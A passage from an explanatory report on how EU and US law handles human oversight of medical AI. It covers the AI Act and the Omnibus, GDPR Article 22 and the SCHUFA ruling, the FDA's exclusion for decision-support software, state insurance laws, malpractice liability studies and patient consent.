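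Medical devices remain in Section A of Annex I, which lists the product laws that apply alongside the AI Act. Section B lists products, such as aircraft, for which the legislators leave most AI requirements to the sector's own law. Negotiators rejected a proposal to move medical devices to Section B, as the law firm Taylor Wessing reports in *Update AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk*, and the Omnibus moved only machinery there. *Artificial intelligence Council Parliament agree to simplify and streamline rules*, from Team-NB, the association of the bodies that assess devices, explains that the AI Act's requirements therefore apply to devices directly. If devices had moved to Section B, the requirements would have reached developers through the device regulations.

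The Omnibus still lets the European Commission limit some of the requirements. By 2 August 2027, the Commission must specify which parts of Articles 9 to 15 and 17 to 25 it will relax where the law governing a product gives at least equivalent protection. These articles include the rules on oversight and the provider's logs. The hospital's duties are in Article 26, so the Commission cannot use this power to relax them.

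Older systems are largely exempt. If a company sells the first unit of a system before August 2028, it can keep selling that system, and the new duties apply only if the design changes significantly. A hospital could therefore buy a system in 2030 that never had to comply with Article 14. Replacing the language model inside it would probably count as a significant change, though the Omnibus does not address this case. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design has not changed, but it is unclear whether this deadline covers every public hospital.

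The rules may change again before they apply. In December 2025, the Commission proposed making device law the main framework for medical AI. On 3 December 2026, the European Parliament's health committee adopted its position on the proposal by 28 votes to 3, with 6 abstentions. According to Calea Europeană's *PE sprijină stimularea inovării și dezvoltarea de noi dispozitive medicale*, a Romanian news report, the committee wants to remove requirements that appear in both sets of rules and have the Commission write specific requirements for medical AI. It also wants rules on documentation and human oversight in health institutions that use high-risk devices. The full Parliament was due to vote between 14 and 17 December, before negotiations with the Council.

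TÜV-Verband, which represents German testing companies, warned on the day of the committee's vote that exemptions from the AI Act could create new risks for patients. Health Action International's *Medical AI at Risk* (2026) argues that copying the safeguards into device law would make them depend on later acts and standards whose timing and scope are not guaranteed. This worry is reasonable, although the AI Act's own timetable has not proved certain either.

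### Which systems count

Some medical systems, such as those for emergency triage, are high-risk because Annex III lists their use. Any other medical system is high-risk only if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, and needs an independent assessment. Under the EU's device rules, software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment usually needs this assessment. But whether a product is a device depends on the purpose its manufacturer intends, so a general chatbot is normally not one, even if a physician asks it for a diagnosis. Many of the experiments on over-reliance used such chatbots. A hospital that officially adopted a general chatbot for diagnosis might itself become the provider of a high-risk system.

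It is also unclear whether the Act covers argumentation systems that combine a language model with a solver that follows fixed rules, as many do. The Omnibus includes symbolic AI and expert systems in its codes for the bodies that assess high-risk AI, so a solver can fall under the Act. However, a recital in the Act excludes systems that only carry out rules written entirely by people, which might exclude an agent like DRAMA. Arnold & Porter's *Virtual And Digital Health Digest* (2026) reports that MedTech Europe, a trade association of device makers, fears similar legal uncertainty about devices that combine rule-based and AI-based functions.

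### When a recommendation is already the decision

The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, applies now. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The Court of Justice's SCHUFA judgment of December 2023 (C-634/21) makes it less certain that a physician's signature takes a hospital outside this rule.

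SCHUFA is a German company that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts. A bank refused a woman a loan after receiving her score. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied the score and that the bank made the decision. The Court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it in deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. The German court had found that a low score led to a refusal in almost all cases. The judges also wanted to close a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, the customer could not use Article 22 against the company that produced the score, and the bank would not be able to explain how the score was calculated.

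The argument that a recipient could catch an infection from a donor heart is one reason among several, and a surgeon who weighs it against the others has not drawn strongly on it in the Court's sense. If the argument rests only on medical literature, it may not involve processing the recipient's data at all. The system's computed recommendation is much closer to a credit score because it combines facts about one patient into a single result. Being refused a donor heart can also affect her far more than being refused a loan.

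It then matters how the surgeons use the recommendation. The Court did not set a percentage, and the rate of agreement can mislead, as these invented figures show:

| Out of 100 recommendations to refuse a transplant | Hospital A | Hospital B |
|---|---|---|
| Surgeons refuse after seeing the advice | 96 | 96 |
| They would have refused without it | 94 | 60 |
| Refusals due to the advice | 2 | 36 |

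In both hospitals, the recommendation leads to a refusal in almost all cases, as SCHUFA's low scores did. But only the surgeons in Hospital B draw strongly on it in the ordinary meaning of the words, while those in Hospital A mostly agree with it. A patient could not use her own file to tell which was happening, and a court probably couldn't either unless the hospital had tested what its surgeons decide without advice.

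There is also reason for caution in applying the judgment to medicine, because it concerned two separate companies. A hospital that runs its own system can usually obtain the information a patient needs, so the main question there is whether the physician's involvement is real. EU data protection authorities stated in guidelines endorsed in 2018 that an organisation cannot avoid Article 22 by fabricating human involvement. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. By that standard, the transplant surgeon's review was real but incomplete.

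If Article 22 applies, the hospital generally needs the patient's explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest, because the system uses health data. The hospital must also protect her rights, which can include asking for human intervention and contesting the decision. In a second credit case in February 2025 (C-203/22), the Court held that people can ask which procedure and principles the company actually applied to their data, and that a complex formula is not a sufficient answer. An argument graph could be a good answer, as long as the reasons in it are the ones that produced the result.

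Article 22 protects patients less when they decide for themselves. If Eric, the stroke survivor, reads an app's advice and chooses lifestyle changes, nobody else has made a decision about him, even if the app strongly influenced him.

### The American exclusion for decision support

In the United States, the main question is whether software is a medical device, which the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains that the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 excluded some decision support from the definition. To qualify, the software must meet four conditions:

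- It does not analyse medical images, or signals such as heart rhythms.
- It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's record or clinical guidelines.
- It supports a health professional or makes recommendations to one, about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
- It enables the professional to review the basis of a recommendation independently, so that she does not rely primarily on it.

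The fourth condition describes much of what argumentation systems are designed to offer, because a physician can read the reasons, trace each to its source and see which objections failed. But in the transplant case, the recommendation was based partly on the mediator's exclusion of the laboratory result, and the surgeon could not review that exclusion. A confidence score from a language model causes a similar problem, since she can see the number but not what produced it.

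Under the statutory wording in Hooper Lundy's copy, the developer must intend the software to enable independent review, but nobody has to show that physicians carry it out. A system with excellent citations could therefore qualify even if its users accepted citations that did not support the answer, as some of CORA's users did.

The exclusion also rewards transparency with less regulatory scrutiny. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) explains that the FDA regulates decision support as a device if it fails the conditions, and does not regulate the rest. This makes sense if the physician does the checking that the FDA would otherwise do. If she doesn't, an excluded system may reach patients though neither she nor the FDA has checked it.

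The FDA revised its guidance on 6 January 2026 and replaced that version on 29 January, according to Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026). The guidance is not binding, but it shows how the agency reads the law. The FDA used to require a list of options. It now will not enforce the device rules against software that gives only one recommendation, if that is the only clinically appropriate option and the software meets the other conditions. In one experiment, radiologists followed wrong diagnoses more often when the diagnoses came in a list, though the FDA's old preference for lists had a plausible purpose.

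The revision also affects urgent decisions. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) explains that the agency now treats lack of time under the fourth condition, because a professional in a hurry may be unable to review the basis of a recommendation. National Law Review adds that the FDA will consider how automated the software is. Covington criticises the agency for not explaining which decisions count as time-critical. Sepsis treatment probably would, but it is harder to predict whether a decision about a donor heart, which stays usable for a few hours, would count.

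The exclusion covers only recommendations to professionals, so systems that advise patients do not qualify. CONSULT would be ineligible for that reason and because it analyses heart-rhythm signals. Covington notes that the new guidance does not address decision support for patients, who are the users least able to check it.

### State laws that reserve decisions

Several American states have gone further and reserved certain decisions for people. California, Texas and Arizona restrict how insurers and their reviewers use software when refusing to cover treatment, and Illinois restricts AI in psychotherapy. Texas also regulates practitioners who use AI for diagnosis.

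| Law | Whom it covers | What a person has to do |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 1120, since January 2025 | Health plans and disability insurers | A licensed physician or other competent health professional decides whether treatment is medically necessary, and software may not deny, delay or modify care on that ground |
| Texas SB 815, since September 2025 | Agents who review treatment for insurers | An automated system may not make an adverse decision "wholly or partly" |
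| Arizona HB 2175, since July 2026 | Health insurers | A medical director individually reviews denials based on medical necessity, and may not rely solely on someone else's recommendation |
| Illinois HB 1806, since August 2025 | Therapy and psychotherapy | A licensed professional reviews and approves any treatment plan that AI generates, and AI may not make therapeutic decisions independently |
| Texas SB 1188, since September 2025 | Practitioners who use AI for diagnosis | The practitioner stays within the scope of her licence and reviews the records that AI creates |

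The first three laws protect a physician's recommendation, and her patient, from a refusal by software, but they do not determine which treatment she recommends. Their reach is also limited because many Americans are covered by employers that pay for their workers' care directly, and federal law generally prevents states from applying insurance rules to those employers.

The words "solely" and "partly" lead to very different results. Suppose an insurer's software suggests an argument for refusing an operation, such as that the patient has not tried physiotherapy. The medical director reads her file, finds the argument convincing and refuses. In Arizona, this appears to be lawful because he also used his own judgement. In Texas, the patient could argue that the software partly made the decision. The insurer would reply that the software only prepared the file, and Texas law allows software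 for administrative support. The answer depends on how much influence a suggestion may have before it becomes part of the decision. The Texas wording comes closest to regulating the software's actual influence, while the other laws mainly regulate who has formal authority to decide.

### Liability for following or rejecting advice

A patient who sues a doctor for negligence usually has to show that the doctor's care fell below the professional standard and caused harm. Using AI does not change this test. In a 2019 article in the medical journal *JAMA*, W. Nicholson Price, Sara Gerke and Glenn Cohen applied it to American physicians who use AI. A physician who follows wrong advice to depart from standard care is likely to be liable for the resulting harm. If she rejects correct advice to depart from it, she probably isn't liable, even though the patient is harmed. The safest way to avoid liability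 is therefore to give standard care whatever the system recommends. This makes the system least useful when it correctly recommends unusual care.

Jurors may see it differently. Kevin Tobia, Aileen Nielsen and Alexander Stremitzer (2021) gave 2,000 American adults a case in which a physician chose a drug dose after receiving AI advice and the patient was harmed. When the AI had recommended the standard dose, participants judged the physician more favourably if he had followed the advice. When it had recommended an unusual dose, rejecting the advice did not help him in the same way. Participants could thus count both following advice and giving standard care in the physician's favour.

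Michael Bernstein and colleagues (2025) studied the opposite mistake. They asked 1,334 American adults whether a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed or lung cancer had failed in his duty of care.

| What the AI found | Against the radiologist, brain bleed (%) | Against the radiologist, lung cancer (%) |
|---|---|---|
| It also missed the problem | 50 | 64 |
| There was no AI | 56 | 65 |
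| It detected the problem | 73 | 79 |

The radiologist made the same mistake in every row. He looked considerably worse when he had disagreed with an AI that was right, but agreeing with an AI that was wrong did not clearly make him look better than having no AI.

Participants can easily forget how often such a system raises false alarms. If it flags 100 scans and only 10 show a bleed, a radiologist who dismisses the other 90 is doing his job, but a jury will hear only about a bleed he missed. Participants who were told the AI's error rate blamed the radiologist less, at least in the case of the brain bleed. A hospital that records its system's false alarms could therefore protect its radiologists as well as its patients.

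Whether the radiologist reads the scan before seeing the AI's result may also matter. In a later experiment by the same group, about 75 per cent of participants found against a radiologist who had read the scan once, with the AI's result, compared with about 53 per cent when the radiologist had first read it alone and then again with the AI. Jurors seem to value an independent first judgement, but the second radiologist had also read the scan twice, which may explain some of the difference.

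These were short written cases without lawyers, expert witnesses or a jury's discussion, and concerned only the United States. They still give a physician reason to expect that rejecting advice will be hard to defend if the advice was right. This could lead her to follow the system's advice even when she has the legal right to overrule it.

The patient may instead sue the manufacturer. The EU's new Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI, as a product and covers products put on the market after 9 December 2026. The injured person must prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. If the manufacturer refuses a court order to disclose relevant evidence, the court must presume that the product was defective, though the manufacturer can rebut this. A company that kept no record of rejected arguments might therefore find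 it harder to defend its mediator. The Commission has withdrawn a separate proposal on liability for AI, so claims against the surgeon or the hospital still fall mainly under national law.

### What the patient must be told

Consent law requires a doctor to explain a treatment's important risks and its alternatives. The law is less clear on whether she must also mention that an AI suggested the treatment. Some US states require doctors to disclose what a reasonable physician would, while others require them to disclose what a reasonable patient would want to know. Glenn Cohen concluded in a 2020 article that existing US law probably does not require doctors to disclose the use of AI in most cases. Doctors do not have to tell patients which textbook or colleague they consulted, and AI advice can be similar. The comparison is weaker if the doctor does not examine the advice or if the AI's maker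 has an interest in the choice.

Some states require providers to tell patients when they use AI in their care. Texas requires practitioners who use AI for diagnosis to tell their patients, and a second Texas law, in force since January 2026, requires providers to disclose the use of AI in treatment no later than the date treatment begins, or as soon as reasonably possible in an emergency. California requires a notice on messages that generative AI writes about a patient's health, unless a licensed provider has read and reviewed the message. The exception makes sense if review makes the AI's role unimportant, as it would if the doctor rewrote the message, but she may only have glanced at it before sending it.

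The EU's AI Act requires deployers to tell people when a high-risk system helps make decisions about them, and it gives people a right to an explanation. Both rules cover only the uses listed in Annex III, which leaves out most medical devices, so a patient may not learn that an AI advised her surgeon. A patient who talks directly to a chatbot has more protection, because since August 2026 providers have had to make it clear that she is dealing with an AI.

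The rules on alternatives may protect a patient more than a notice about AI. In the United Kingdom, a doctor must discuss reasonable alternatives with the patient. Since the Supreme Court's 2023 judgment in *McCulloch v Forth Valley Health Board*, the doctor has used professional judgement to identify those alternatives, provided a responsible body of medical opinion supports that judgement. Suppose an AI system leaves radiotherapy off its list of treatments for a patient with cancer of the larynx, and the doctor, who sees only operations, never mentions it. The doctor would find it difficult to rely on *McCulloch*, because she never considered radiotherapy and so did not judge it unreasonable. Telling the patient that AI was used would not correct the omission.

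### Rules that assume people will notice

The main criticism of oversight rules is that they rely on people to do what many cannot do reliably. IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* quotes an expert who complains that too many people see oversight "as a panacea" and stop worrying once a human is involved. Even physicians trained in AI did worse when the AI's advice contained planted errors, which suggests that awareness alone offers little protection.

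*Automation bias in the AI Act* applies this criticism to Article 14. The provider must enable overseers to remain aware of automation bias, but the bias also comes from the system's design and from working conditions, which the hospital controls. The duty is also hard to enforce, because an inspector can check whether the manual contains a warning but not whether a surgeon had it in mind when making a decision. The Omnibus has softened the Act's general duty on training. Providers and hospitals must now take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, but need not guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level.

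Defenders of the Act can point out that awareness is only one item on the list. People must also be able to oversee the system effectively, and the provider must build in protective measures where technically feasible. A provider that relied on a warning alone could fail to meet both requirements. The same paper proposes that the technical standards for the Act draw on research into automation bias and how people work with AI. The Union postponed the high-risk rules partly because the standards were late. The people drafting the standards now have time to include tests with clinicians, although nothing obliges them to.

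The FDA takes a different approach to urgent decisions. If the physician has no time to check the software's advice, the agency does not assume that she will, and it regulates the software as a device. The same reasoning could apply when she has time but lacks the knowledge to check it, or when the system hides the objection she would need. The United Kingdom may also start to rely less on the individual user. According to Arnold & Porter, its government has accepted recommendations for medical AI that include approval in stages and closer monitoring after a product reaches the market.

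The legal scholar Ben Green proposes a more demanding rule. In 2022, he examined 41 policies on human oversight of algorithms in government and concluded that people are mostly unable to do what the policies expect. Worse, the promise of oversight can make a faulty system look acceptable. He would require an institution to show, before using an algorithm, that the algorithm suits the task and that evidence supports the proposed form of oversight.

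For a transplant system, the hospital could give surgeons 100 past cases, 20 of them with a decisive objection missing, and count how many of those 20 bad recommendations they reject. If they caught only 4, the hospital could not honestly present their signature as a safeguard. It would have to improve the display, add a second reviewer or show that the system was safe enough without the surgeons' review. The test would take time and money, and surgeons who know they are being tested may be more careful than usual. But it would show whether oversight works before a patient depends on it. Neither Article 14 nor the American exclusion expressly requires such a check.
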